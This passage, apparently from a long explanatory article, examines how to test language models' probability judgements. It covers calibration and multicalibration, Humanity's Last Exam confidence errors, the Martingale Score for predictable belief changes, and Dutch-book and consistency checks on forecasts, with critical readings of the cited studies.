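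A tester can estimate the bias by treating the model's stated probabilities as correct, drawing random outcomes from them many times, and computing the ECE each time. Only an ECE well above these simulated values is a sign of miscalibration. ffrench-Constant and colleagues also provide smoothed reliability diagrams, which avoid abrupt bin boundaries, and use the Brier score as their main measure because it needs no bins.

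### Calibrated on which questions?

A model can be calibrated over a whole test but miscalibrated on the part that matters to a particular user. Suppose it answers 1,000 questions about drug pairs with 80% confidence and gets 800 right. It gets 450 right out of 500 about common drugs, and 350 out of 500 about rare ones. The model is calibrated overall, but a patient who takes a rare drug sees 80% confidence in an answer that has a 70% chance of being right.

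A model's calibration can differ between languages. *Beyond the Final Layer* (2025) reports that LLaMA3, an English-centred model from Meta, was calibrated only in English, and that Aya, a model built to be multilingual, was overconfident in every language. *Who Pays for Efficient Inference?* (2026) reviews earlier studies that also found worse calibration in languages with little training text and in languages very different from English.

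Multicalibration is a stricter requirement designed for this problem. The tester lists groups of questions, which may overlap, such as questions about rare drugs, questions in Spanish and questions about elderly patients. The model must be calibrated within each group. *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models* (2026) measures the squared gap between confidence and accuracy at each confidence level within a group, weights each level by how often it occurs, and calls a predictor approximately multicalibrated if the total is small for every group. If medicine is one of the groups, the scores should be trustworthy on average across medical questions.

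One way to achieve this is to correct a model's stated probabilities in steps. Each step picks a group and a confidence level where the success rate differs from the stated probability, then shifts the predictions there by the difference. The steps repeat until no large gap remains. In the drug example, the answers about common drugs would move to 0.9 and those about rare drugs to 0.7. Each correction lowers the Brier score by the squared gap times the share of answers affected. Together, these two corrections move every answer by 0.1, so the score falls by 0.1², or 0.01. The process must end because a Brier score can't go below zero.

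Checking calibration within groups requires a lot of data. Twenty groups with ten confidence levels each make 200 combinations, and about a hundred answers in each would require 20,000 scored answers, or fewer if the groups overlap. The check also doesn't protect groups that nobody thought to list. Listing every possible group wouldn't solve this, because a group containing a single question has a success rate of either 0 or 1, so only a forecaster who is certain and always right could pass.

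The groups must also be based on features known before anyone scores the answers. Matta and colleagues overlook this in one of their arguments against calibration. They take a perfectly calibrated model, pick out the answers it got wrong, and show that its calibration error on those answers is above zero. The arithmetic is correct, but any forecaster who is ever uncertain would fail this test. The discriminating forecaster has seven wrong answers, one at 0.9 and six at 0.4. Their average confidence is 0.47 and none of them is right, so it seems overconfident by 47 points. On its 13 right answers it seems underconfident by 25 points. Neither fact helps anyone judge a new answer, because they don't yet know whether that answer is right or wrong. Their broader point, that calibration on a benchmark doesn't guarantee calibration on particular topics or domains, doesn't depend on this argument.

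Confident errors alone don't show that a model is overconfident, though discussions of them often assume they do. If a model gives 1,000 answers at 0.9 confidence and 100 are wrong, all of its errors are highly confident, yet it is perfectly calibrated. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) plots the confidence of every wrong answer, which isn't enough to distinguish an overconfident model from a calibrated one with mostly high confidences. The paper also compares confidence with accuracy in each confidence band, and that comparison does distinguish them.

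However, it is legitimate to select conjectures by the model's own confidence, because that confidence is known before the outcomes are. ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra chose its own conjectures and kept only those it thought at least 50% likely to be true. If it had been calibrated on conjectures in general, it would also have been calibrated on the ones it kept.

### How well calibrated are current models?

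In 2017, before today's chatbots, *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo et al.) found that the neural networks of the time were overconfident. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath et al., 2022) was more encouraging. It found that language models had useful information about which of their answers were right, though this ability did not transfer reliably to new kinds of task. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 later found that training on human feedback had made the model's calibration worse. People often repeat that result as if it held for language models in general.

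Testers now mostly ask models to state their confidence as a number, because many providers no longer reveal the token probabilities that Kadavath's team and OpenAI used. Models also now reason at length before they answer. The effect of human feedback seems to depend on the model and the measure. Matta and colleagues compared Llama-3.1-70B with a version that Nvidia had trained further on human feedback. They measured confidence by the agreement between repeated answers. The RMS calibration error improved slightly, from 0.365 to 0.325, but AUROC fell from 0.591 to 0.498, which is no better than guessing. The comparison used only 200 questions, so some of the change may be due to chance.

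#### Stated confidence on short questions

ffrench-Constant and colleagues put 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions to 15 models, three times each. The questions covered spatial reasoning, precise arithmetic, exact words from well-known books, and facts that a model could hardly know, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. Guessing among four options and always saying 25% would give an expected Brier score of 0.1875. ffrench-Constant and colleagues report 0.103 for both Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, and 0.105 for a human volunteer who had internet access and one minute per question. Five models did worse than the guessing baseline. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 0.367, worse than the 0.25 it could have had by saying 50% every time.

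The paper treats the Brier score as a measure of calibration, but the score also depends on how often each model is right. Weather forecasters who predict the same days all have the same uncertainty term in their scores. Each language model is judged on its own answers, so a more accurate model starts with an advantage. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was right 82.7% of the time and would have scored 0.143 by always stating 82.7% confidence. The volunteer was right 70.5% of the time and would have scored 0.208 by always stating 70.5%. Compared with these baselines, the volunteer's actual confidence ratings halved the score, while Gemini's reduced it by 28%. On this small test, the volunteer seems to have been much better than Gemini at telling which of their answers were likely to be right. Claude Opus 4.6, which the paper calls the best-calibrated model, was underconfident on all four types of question.

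Within the GPT-5 family, the Brier score improved from 0.141 at low reasoning effort to 0.117 at the standard setting, then worsened slightly to 0.121 at high effort. Refusals complicate all of these comparisons. Some models declined to quote copyrighted books, and ffrench-Constant and colleagues scored each refusal as a random guess at 25%. They argue that leaving refusals out would unfairly improve the scores of models that decline the hardest questions.

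Matta and colleagues did leave them out when they tested Qwen-30B-A3B-Thinking, a fairly small model, on 1,500 short factual questions from the SimpleQA collection. They compared three of the readouts from the previous section.

| Readout | RMS calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Stated number | 0.778 | 0.559 |
| Token probabilities for "true" and "false" | 0.700 | 0.596 |
| Agreement among 16 answers | 0.251 | 0.825 |

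The stated numbers were nearly all close to 100%, so an error of 0.778 implies that only about a fifth of the answers were right. But the model's repeated answers often disagreed on questions it couldn't answer. A tester who had only asked for a number would have concluded that the model had almost no information about which answers were right, when its repeated answers contained that information. Larger models may behave differently, since Smolin and Wilder found that the best models' stated numbers predicted their other outputs well.

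#### Humanity's Last Exam

The longest public record of calibration errors comes from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI. Models state their confidence in each answer, and the leaderboard lists RMS calibration errors in percentage points. In the August 2025 leaderboard, Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam*, the best accuracy was 25.3%, and the ten most accurate models had errors between 34 and 80. In the late 2026 leaderboard, Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam*, the best accuracy is 54.8%, and the errors listed for nine of the ten leading models range from 20 to 57. Among the models named in Wikipedia's *Humanity's Last Exam*, GPT-5.4 Pro has an accuracy of 44.3% and an error of 38, and Claude Opus 4.7 has an accuracy of 36.2% and an error of 47.

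Some of this improvement came from higher accuracy, without any better judgment of confidence. A model that always states 90% confidence has an error of 80 points if it gets a tenth of the questions right and 40 points if it gets half of them right. But models with nearly the same accuracy can also have very different errors. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview gets 46.4% right with an error of 51 points, while the second-place model gets 46.5% right with an error of 20. The difference between average confidence and accuracy can't exceed the RMS error, so the second-place model's average confidence was at most about 67%. It was still poorly calibrated, but much more cautious than a model that is nearly always certain.

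These figures are a poor guide to calibration on ordinary questions, because of how the organizers chose the test questions. Contributors could submit a question with an exact answer only if several leading models got it wrong, and a multiple-choice question only if the models did no better than chance. About 13,000 of more than 70,000 submissions passed. For the models used in the screening, this comes close to selecting the questions they had already answered wrongly. A calibrated model that gives 90% confidence to many answers will get about a tenth of them wrong, and if the test keeps only that tenth, the model will seem severely overconfident. Scale Labs treare the calibration errors of more than 80 points at the test's launch as strong evidence of confabulation, but the screening could have produced much of that error. Later models were not used in the screening, though they may well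 share many of the earlier models' mistakes.

Faulty answer keys have a similar effect. According to Wikipedia, the research organization FutureHouse estimated in 2025 that around 30% of the answers to text-only chemistry and biology questions could be wrong, and the test's creators partly replicated the finding. If that is right, a model that was always right and always certain would have a calibration error of about 30 points on those questions. But those questions make up less than a fifth of the test, so their wrong answers can't account for the errors of 40 or 50 points that most leading models still have.

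#### Harder tasks and developers' reports

Tests outside question-and-answer collections also find overconfidence. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* had models search for evidence and rate their confidence in their answers from 0 to 100. GPT-5.6 Sol rated almost all of its answers between 90 and 100, and the models were right far less often than such ratings imply. Claude Fable 5 spread its ratings over more levels. In *SciPredict* (2026), models predicted the results of experiments in the natural sciences, and their confidence did not separate right predictions from wrong ones. Human experts' confidence did rise with their accuracy, so it was possible to judge which predictions were more likely to be right.

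Developers could publish calibration results for far more kinds of question than outside testers can cover. But Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found no calibration results in the nine technical reports they examined, so a user who wants to know how often a new model is right when it states 90% confidence usually has to rely on outside tests or run one.

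## Can its changes of mind be predicted in advance?

To judge whether new evidence moved a system's credence by the right amount, a tester has to know roughly how strong that evidence was. Without knowing this, the tester can still check whether the system's average change in credence could be predicted from its starting credence.

Suppose the patient's model gives a 20% chance that the two drugs interact dangerously and is about to search for case reports. It expects to find one with a probability of 0.2, and its credence would then rise to 0.6. Otherwise its credence will fall to 0.1. The average of the two possible posteriors, weighted by their probabilities, equals the prior:

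0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.2

An example of 100 drug pairs like this one, 20 of them dangerous, shows why. The search finds reports on 20 pairs, of which 12 are dangerous, and nothing on the other 80, of which 8 are dangerous. Searching sorts the 20 dangerous pairs into two groups but can't change how many there are. Mathematicians call a quantity whose expected future value equals its present value a martingale, and this rule for credences is the martingale property.

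A model that expected its credence to average 0.3 after the search would already have grounds for giving a credence of 0.3 now. The direction of a change can still be predictable under the rule. In the example, the credence falls four times out of five, but a rise is four times as large as a fall.

This gives a test that doesn't require knowing which drug pairs are dangerous. The tester collects many questions on which the model starts at about 20%, lets it search, and averages the new credences. If the average is 30%, something is wrong. But the rule applies to what the model expects to find, which may differ from what it finds. If the model expects reports on 20 pairs in 100 and the search turns up reports on 40, its credences will average 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.3 even if it updates exactly as planned. The fault is then in its expectations, and its response to the evidence may be good.

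### The Martingale Score

He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, turned the rule into a single number. They recorded credences before and after reasoning on many questions and fitted a straight line:

change = M × prior + constant

The score is the slope M, which should be zero if the martingale property holds. A positive score means that high credences tend to rise and low ones to fall, while a negative score means that both tend to move back towards the middle. With a score of 0.1, two credences that start 10 points apart end up 11 points apart on average. The score ignores the constant, so a model that raised every credence by ten points would score zero even though it obviously violates the martingale property.

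The questions came from three domains. In forecasting, the models estimated the chances of events listed on the prediction sites Metaculus and Polymarket. In paper review, they used a submission's abstract and reviews to decide whether a machine learning conference should accept it. The third set came from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post opinions and invite others to argue against them. The six models were GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1 and V3, Gemini 2.0 Flash, and Llama 4 Scout and Maverick, all released in 2024 or 2025 and far behind today's best. Each was tested with no special instruction, with an instruction to think critically, and with one to argue only for its existing belief. The models either reasoned step by step (chain of thought) or debated a copy of themselves.

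With chain of thought, 51 of the 54 combinations of model, instruction and domain had a positive score. The reported means were 0.037 for forecasting, 0.086 for paper review and 0.103 for ChangeMyView. Each score is a slope per reasoning step, so the effect can accumulate. If the slope held for ten steps, with 0.5 as the point of no change, a credence of 0.60 would drift to about 0.64 at a slope of 0.037 and to about 0.77 at a slope of 0.103.

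The paper-review mean of 0.086 is too high. The 18 scores behind it give that figure only if three negative scores are counted as positive, and with the correct signs they average 0.057. All three came from models told to argue only for their existing belief, which should have produced the most entrenchment. It did in forecasting, where scores averaged 0.062 with that instruction, 0.031 with no instruction and 0.018 with the instruction to think critically.

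Another difficulty is that He and colleagues had GPT-4o estimate the credences rather than asking the tested models for probabilities. GPT-4o read the reasoning and gave a credence after each step, under instructions to give its own assessment as an "independent third-party observer". The first credence in each series was GPT-4o's opinion before it had read any of the reasoning. If a judge starts out cautious and becomes surer while reading an argument for a view it already favoured, the score will be positive whatever the tested model believed. Other judge models' ratings correlated with GPT-4o's at 0.75 to 0.78, and those of two human raters, on 20 problems or fewer, at 0.88 and 0.72. Different readers therefore react to these texts in similar ways, but their reactions may still differ from the credences of the model that wrote them.

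### Does a positive score mean entrenchment?

He and colleagues interpret a positive score as belief entrenchment, a tendency to update in favour of one's existing opinion regardless of the evidence. But a reasoner whose first credences are too close to 50% will also get a positive score. Suppose that 72% of the claims it first gives a credence of 70% are true, as are 28% of the claims it first gives 30%. If good reasoning moves its credences to 72% and 28% on average, they change by +2 and −2 points. These changes differ by 4 points and the first credences differ by 40, so the score is 0.1. That is about the ChangeMyView mean, even though both average changes are improvements.

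Something like this may happen when models do research. *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026) followed two forecasting agents as they gathered information, and both became more confident on all three sets of questions. One agent's mean Brier score also improved on all three, for instance from 0.200 to 0.160 on 229 ForecastBench questions. The paper doesn't calculate a Martingale Score, but it shows that confidence can grow while forecasts get better. In He and colleagues' own data, reasoning also had a slight tendency to move credences towards the truth.

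A score of zero doesn't guarantee that a system is open-minded either. A system that never updates also scores zero, because its change on every question is zero. The score is informative only alongside evidence that the system changes its mind when it should.

Random error in the measured credences pushes the score down. If a reading of the prior happens to be too high, the prior looks high and the change that follows looks too low, so the two become negatively correlated. For an ideal reasoner, the expected score is

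−(error variance) / (true variance + error variance)

If the true priors have a variance of 0.04 and the readings add an error variance of 0.01, this gives −0.01/0.05 = −0.2, which is larger in magnitude than any of the chain-of-thought scores. Independent errors like these can't explain He and colleagues' positive scores, and would mean that the true slopes are higher. But they could produce a score of zero when there is real entrenchment, or make a sound reasoner seem to overreact.

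*LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (Akke, Yang and colleagues, 2026) derives this formula and a correction for it. The correction needs at least three readings in a row. It uses the first reading to predict the change between the second and the third, so the error in the first doesn't affect that change. On a simulated ideal reasoner with noisy readings, the uncorrected score was −0.035 and the corrected score was 0.002, with an interval that included zero. The correction assumes that errors in successive readings are independent, which may not be true when one judge fills in a whole series at once.

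Akke and colleagues then tested five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, that chose chemical and biological experiments over ten rounds and saw the results after each. A judge model estimated from their reasoning how likely they thought each ingredient was to belong to the best combination. Even after correction, the scores were negative in every round, so the models' high credences tended to fall and their low ones tended to rise. A second check also found that the models' credences moved more than their uncertainty fell. For a reasoner who satisfies the martingale property, the expected squared change in a credence equals the expected fall in uncertainty, measured for a yes-or-no claim as p(1 − p). In the drug example, the expected squared change is 0.2 × 0.4² + 0.8 × 0.1² = 0.04, and uncertainty falls from 0.16 to an average of 0.12.

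Akke and colleagues conclude that the models overreact to new data rather than cling to their prior opinions. But overconfident first guesses would produce the same pattern, just as underconfident ones produce a positive score. Consistent with this, the credences moved about three times as far after the first results as in later rounds. Either way, the finding doesn't contradict He and colleagues, whose models received no new data while they reasoned.

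### The link with accuracy

He et al. defend their interpretation of the Martingale Score by comparing it with the Brier score. They treat each combination of model, instruction and reasoning method as one data point, based on more than 100 questions. In chain-of-thought forecasting, a Martingale Score of zero corresponds to a Brier score slightly below the 0.25 that a forecaster would get by always saying 50%. A Martingale Score of 0.04 corresponds to a higher, and therefore worse, Brier score.

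This comparison uses the size of the Martingale Score without its sign, so it counts overreaction and entrenchment as the same fault. It also has less support than the paper's main text suggests. The main text describes a positive correlation in every setting with known outcomes, but the limitations section says the study does not show one for paper review, perhaps because acceptance decisions are noisy. ChangeMyView has no correct answers. Only forecasting, the domain with the lowest scores, therefore supports using the score where nobody can check the answers.

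Even there, the paper goes too far in claiming to have demonstrated causality. The instruction to argue only for an existing belief also forbids mentioning the opposing view, which could both worsen forecasts and raise the score. He and colleagues control for the choice of instruction in some of their calculations, but they never varied only the predictability of a model's updates to see whether the model's accuracy changed.

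### Thinking without new facts

The derivation of the martingale property assumed that the model was about to learn something, but in the chain-of-thought experiments it had all its information from the start and only wrote out its reasoning. Standard probability theory offers little guidance here, because its ideal reasoner has already worked out everything that follows from what it knows, so more thinking would never change its credences. But a real person glancing at 391 might reasonably give a 50% probability that it is prime, then find that it equals 17 × 23 and lower that to 0%. A bystander who knew the factors could have predicted the change, even though the person made no mistake in updating.

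A practical version of the rule still applies. If a model's first answers of 70% regularly become 72% after it has reasoned, whoever runs the model could learn this pattern and add the two points at the start. A positive score therefore shows that the first answers leave out something predictable. It doesn't show that the later reasoning was biased, since that reasoning may have corrected the first answers.

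The rule does apply strictly in one case where a model receives no new information. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, gave models a series of observations, such as coin flips, and had them continue it. Flips that a model invents carry no information about the coin, so they shouldn't change its predictions on average. Suppose a reasoner has seen five heads in eight flips and estimates the chance of heads by adding one to the heads and two to the flips, which gives (5 + 1)/(8 + 2) = 0.6. If it invents a head, its estimate rises to 7/11, and if it invents a tail, it falls to 6/11. Since it invents heads 60% of the time, its average estimate stays at 0.6 × 7/11 + 0.4 × 6/11 = 0.6.

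The models ranged from Llama 2 and GPT-3 to GPT-4, all long out of date. After seeing 50 real coin flips, most of them stayed within the limits set by an ideal reasoner when they generated 25 more, with GPT-4 as the main exception. Violations became more frequent when they generated 100. Most of the models also failed with numbers drawn from a bell curve, and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 failed with made-up patient records. Falck and colleagues call these changes "introspective hallucinations", because the models' predictions changed in response to nothing but their own output. They concluded that the way models learn from examples in a prompt is not Bayesian, meaning that it doesn't follow Bayes' rule, the formula in probability theory for revising a credence in the light of evidence.

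Even a good approximation would produce some of the failures on long series. If a model has a 1% chance of going wrong at each flip, it will do so at least once in 22% of series of 25 flips and in 63% of series of 100. Falck and colleagues recognise this and rely mainly on the shorter series.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, looked for the same fault in a more ordinary task. They had two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-3-7B, answer one multiple-choice question many times in a single reply. They told the models to treat every answer as an independent draw from their own probabilities. Kim and colleagues then averaged the token probabilities at each position over many replies. The averages drifted for roughly the first five answers and then settled. A larger model, OLMo-3.1-32B, showed the same pattern.

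Once the answers settle, they are consistent with one another but still differ from the first. Kim and colleagues also note that a stable average is not enough for the martingale property. A model that tended to switch answers each time could keep a constant average over many replies, even though its next answer was predictable from its last.

Credences that have settled are not necessarily better. On about 200 questions from CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, Llama was right 78% of the time when asked once, but only 50% of the time when Kim and colleagues took its answer from the long series. Starting the series with five separately generated answers reduced the drift and brought accuracy back to 78%, but the expected calibration error rose from 0.127 to 0.197. Kim and colleagues also trained the model to make its early predictions match its later ones. With five starting answers,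 this version had an error of 0.067 on CommonsenseQA. On science questions from another test, its error was 0.085 with five starting answers but 0.194 with one, compared with 0.125 for the original model asked once.

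## Do its judgements agree with one another?

A tester can also check whether a model's credences on related claims are coherent without giving it new information. The table lists five of the rules that coherent credences follow, each with an invented example of a violation.

| Rule | Requirement | Violation |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | A claim and its denial add up to 100% | 70% for "safe", 40% for "not safe" |
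| Conjunction | Two claims together are no likelier than either alone | 20% for bleeding, 30% for bleeding and a hospital stay |
| Entailment | If A implies B, B is at least as likely as A | 30% for stomach bleeding, 20% for any bleeding |
| Product rule | P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B if A) | 40% for bleeding, 50% for a hospital stay if there is bleeding, 30% for both |
| Paraphrase | Two wordings of one claim get the same credence | 70% for "safe together", 55% for "can be combined without harm" |

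The conjunction rule is a special case of entailment, because "A and B" implies A. The probability of a conjunction also has a lower limit. If two claims each have a probability of 80%, the probability that both are true must be at least 60%. Breaking any of these rules shows that at least one figure is wrong, but not which one.

### A bet that loses either way

The best-known argument for obeying these rules concerns betting. Suppose that someone with a credence of 0.7 in a claim will buy or sell, for 70 cents, a ticket that pays $1 if the claim is true. If this person has a credence of 0.7 in "safe" and 0.4 in "not safe", a bookmaker can sell them both tickets for $1.10. Exactly one ticket will pay $1, so they are certain to lose 10 cents. If their credences are 0.5 and 0.4, the bookmaker can instead buy both tickets from them for 90 cents and collect $1. In both cases the bookmaker profits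 without knowing anything about drugs. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book, and the mathematician Bruno de Finetti showed that people who break the rules of probability expose themselves to one.

But a language model has no money to lose, and a person can refuse to bet. In 1998 the philosopher James Joyce gave an argument that doesn't involve betting. He proved that for any incoherent set of credences, some coherent set is closer to the truth however things turn out. For example, replacing credences of 0.7 that the drugs are safe and 0.4 that they aren't with 0.65 and 0.35 lowers the sum of the squared errors from 0.25 to 0.245 if the drugs are safe, and from 0.85 to 0.845 if they aren't.

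### Do the rules apply to a language model?

Joyce's argument matters only to someone who is trying to have accurate credences. *Are language models rational?* (Hofweber, Hase and colleagues, 2024) asks whether language models are trying to do that. It distinguishes irrational things, such as a person with contradictory beliefs, from arational things, such as a toaster, to which the norms of rationality don't apply.

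On their account, a model that has only learned to predict text is arational too. Being false is a defect in a belief but not in something merely imagined. Training on text shapes a model's internal states according to how well they help predict the next word, so a false representation that predicts well is not defective either. The text also contradicts itself, so a model that has learned it faithfully might give both a claim and its denial a probability above 50%. Requiring coherence would then conflict with the model's task of predicting text.

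Further training can change this. When developers reward truthful answers, truth becomes part of what the model's internal states are for, and Hofweber and colleagues argue that these states can then be beliefs, to which coherence norms apply. They raise the objection that human raters reward what they believe to be true, which may be false. They leave this open but note that people face a similar problem, because their senses may connect them only to how things appear.

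Another difficulty is that a language model assigns probabilities to words, not to claims. Hofweber and colleagues reply by defining a model's credence much as in the token-probability readout, except that they count every form of "yes" or "no". This definition doesn't require the credences in a claim and its denial to add up to 1, so a model can have credences and still break the negation rule.

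Their account makes failures hard to interpret. A chatbot has usually gone through both kinds of training, so when it gives contradictory answers, it could have lapsed in rationality or successfully learned contradictory text. To tell which, researchers would have to train models on text they knew to be consistent, and checking a large body of text for consistency is extremely hard.

Matta and colleagues avoid the question by testing only whether any single assignment of probabilities could have produced the confidences a model reports, without assuming that the model is rational. If none could, a patient or a hospital can't safely use those figures as probabilities, whatever the model was trained to do. The tests are therefore worth running even on models to which, according to Hofweber and colleagues, the norms don't apply.

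### Incoherence as a trader's profit

The 10 cents in the Dutch book is a poor measure of incoherence, because a trader who faced fixed prices could repeat the bets without limit. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, instead treat forecasts as the opening prices of a market maker who adjusts them in response to trades. A trader who moves the price of a claim from 0.7 to p gains ln p − ln 0.7 if the claim is true and ln(1 − p) − ln 0.3 if it is false. This is also the amount by which the change improves the logarithmic score. The incoherence of a set of forecasts is the largest profit that the trader can guarantee by moving the prices. For a claim with a forecast of a and its denial with a forecast of b, it is

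−2 ln(√(a(1 − b)) + √((1 − a)b))

Forecasts of 0.7 for "safe" and 0.4 for "not safe" let the trader earn 0.011 whether or not the drugs are safe. The trader moves the price of "safe" from 0.7 to 0.652 and the price of "not safe" from 0.4 to 0.348. If the drugs are safe, the trader loses 0.072 on "safe" and gains 0.083 on "not safe". If they aren't, the trader gains 0.149 on "safe" and loses 0.138 on "not safe".

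The measure penalises the same error more heavily near 0 and 1. Forecasts of 0.5 and 0.6 have an incoherence of 0.010, while forecasts of 0.89 and 0.01 have an incoherence of 0.057, although both pairs miss a total of 1 by 0.1. Paleka and colleagues count any set of forecasts with an incoherence of 0.01 or more as a failure, so 0.7 and 0.4 fail narrowly.

Their ten checks include the five rules in the table, several rules for "or", and a product rule for three events. They also include the averaging rule behind the martingale property. (In a recent test of that rule, *Latent Coherence* (2026) reports that coherence varied about 4.5-fold across seven frontier models.)

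Paleka and colleagues took 242 questions from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold and generated 1,000 more from news articles, all about events between May and August 2024, after the models' training data ended. GPT-4o combined the questions into logically related sets, and another model call rejected sets that lacked the intended structure. Forecasters built on eight models, from Llama 3.1 8B to OpenAI's o1-preview, then answered each question in a set separately. All eight models are far behind today's best.

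On questions from the forecasting sites, the reasoning model o1-mini failed 58% of the negation checks, 56% of the paraphrase checks and 24% of the conjunction checks. Careless answers pass the conjunction check more easily because it allows a range of values, while the other two demand an exact match, so the lower rate doesn't show that the model was better at conjunctions. The similar failure rates for negation and paraphrase suggest that the word "not" wasn't the main problem, since a forecaster whose numbers shifted with every change of wording would fail both checks about equally often.

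#### The link with forecasting accuracy

Forecasters with more coherent answers tended to have better (lower) Brier scores. Across all ten checks, the correlation between incoherence and the Brier score was 0.62 for the forecasting-site questions and 0.49 for the news questions. Paleka and colleagues left out forecasters that did worse than always saying 50%, since including them would have made the correlation look stronger. The correlations were highest for the product rules, at 0.92 and 0.71 for two events and 0.78 and 0.75 for three. For negation, the correlation was 0.60 on one set of questions and −0.36 on the other, and for the averaging rule it was 0.20 and −0.11.

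Part of the correlation arises because better models are both more coherent and better at forecasting. The error rate on MMLU, a general test of knowledge, also correlated with the Brier score, at 0.55 and 0.38 on the two sets of questions. Overall incoherence, measured by the trader's profit, predicted forecasting skill only slightly better than MMLU did. The true correlation for the two-event product rule is probably lower than 0.92, because that figure is the highest of 40 correlations (from ten checks, two measures of incoherence and two sets of questions) and there were few forecasters. Pure luck is an unlikely explanation, though, since the same rule had a correlation of 0.71 on the news questions.

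Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, extend the betting approach to larger sets of forecasts. They asked language models about events involving stock returns and measured incoherence as the largest profit someone could guarantee by betting against all the answers together. Incoherence was greater when the events had richer logical connections, and irrelevant details in the prompt could increase it by an order of magnitude.

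#### Repairing the forecasts

If incoherent forecasters do worse, removing the incoherence might improve their forecasts. Paleka and colleagues tried this with GPT-4o-mini. For each question, their program created related ones, such as its negation, collected forecasts for all of them, and returned the trader's corrected value for the original question. The program could then repeat this on the corrected forecasts.

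The forecasts became more coherent on whichever rule the program used, most on negation and least on the averaging rule. Using negation and paraphrase together improved coherence on both. But neither coherence on other rules nor Brier scores reliably improved. Because of the cost, Paleka and colleagues tried only a few versions of the method.

This is partly because the correction guarantees a better total score for the whole set of questions, but not for the one the user asked. If the drugs are safe, changing 0.7 to 0.652 makes that answer worse. The guaranteed gain is also tiny. Moving from 0.7 and 0.4 to 0.65 and 0.35 lowers the squared error by an average of 0.0025 per claim, which would be hard to detect with a few hundred questions. The program can also leave contradictions in place. If three wordings of a question get forecasts of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7, and the program corrects each wording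 by comparing it with the next, the first two end up at about 0.55 and 0.65.

### Incoherence in sampled answers

Matta and colleagues tested Qwen-30B-A3B-Thinking for incoherence, using the same readouts as in their calibration tests: stated numbers, token probabilities, and agreement among 16 answers. In one test, they added up the model's confidence in every different answer it gave to a question. At most one could be right, so the total should have been 100%. The total of the stated numbers differed from 100% by an average of more than 500 percentage points, as it would if the model had stated 100% confidence in each of six incompatible answers. However, the model stated each number after a separate attempt at the question, with only that attempt in its context, so the numbers may not describe a single state of belief. The agreement readout can't fail this test, because shares of 16 answers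 always add up to 100%.

To test entailment, Matta and colleagues used 1,500 questions that require two steps. An invented example is "In which country was the chemist who first made this drug born?" The model also answered the second step alone, with the chemist's name supplied. Anyone who can answer the full question can answer the second step, so confidence in the second step should be at least as high. With the agreement readout, confidence in the second step was lower for 31% of the questions. With stated numbers, it was lower for only 4.9%, which they attribute to the model stating almost 100% for everything.

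Sixteen answers are too few to rank two confidences reliably. Suppose the model's true confidence is 0.5 for both the full question and the second step, meaning that on average half of its answers agree and the rest are scattered. The full question will still get the higher sampled confidence 43% of the time, although the true confidences break no rule. If the true confidences are 0.6 for the full question and 0.7 for the second step, the samples will reverse their order roughly one time in five. With 160 answers to each, this would happen only about 3% of the time. No reversal is possible when the model always gives the same answer, so the rate to expect by chance depends on how many questions get varying answers.

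Matta and colleagues give no such baseline, so we can't tell how much of the 31% is noise. They argue that larger samples reveal violations instead of removing them. Their evidence is that the difference in confidence between paraphrases rose from 0.438 to 0.508 as they went from 4 answers to 16, which doesn't show what would happen to entailment. They could have estimated the noise by running the second step twice and counting how often one set of 16 answers gave a higher confidence than the other.

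A perfectly coherent model can also fail this test if it is wrong about the first step. Suppose the model is 90% sure that the chemist was Anna and firmly believes that Anna was German. Its confidence in "Germany" for the full question may be well over 80%. The second step then gives the chemist as Maria, about whom the model has little information, and its confidence in any one country falls to 40%. The second figure is conditional on something the model had thought unlikely, so the entailment rule doesn't apply to the two figures, yet the test would count a violation. The same mismatch affects the paper's test of the product rule, where the agreement readout missed by an average of 0.257.

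Matta and colleagues also ran the entailment test on five other models and found violation rates between 14% and 40%. The standard errors they report imply that each rate comes from only about 14 to 40 questions.

The paper claims more broadly that common readouts break the rules "despite appearing well-calibrated". But the RMS calibration errors it reports range from 0.251 to 0.778, too high for any of the three readouts to appear well calibrated. Elsewhere it calls stated numbers and token probabilities severely miscalibrated. A system can in principle be calibrated and incoherent, but this experiment doesn't provide an example.

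The paper also claims that common ways of reducing calibration error leave violations of the rules unchanged. This was only partly true when Llama-3-8B was told to think step by step. Its calibration error fell by 22% and its sensitivity to paraphrase barely changed, but its average departure from the product rule fell by 41%, from 0.244 to 0.144.

### A model built to give probabilities

Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, found that language models often break the rules of probability in much the same systematic ways as people do. When they asked a model about the same event repeatedly, its answers varied most for events of middling probability, as people's do. They compare the models to the Bayesian Sampler, a theory of human judgement in which people imagine a few cases, count how often the event occurs, and then move their estimate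 towards 50% because so few cases are weak evidence.

*Beyond Calibration* (Li, He and Li, 2026) tested Jev, a system from the company TypeSafe designed to answer yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions with a probability instead of text. Automated systems can act on these probabilities directly, for instance by flagging a claim when the probability of "yes" passes a threshold.

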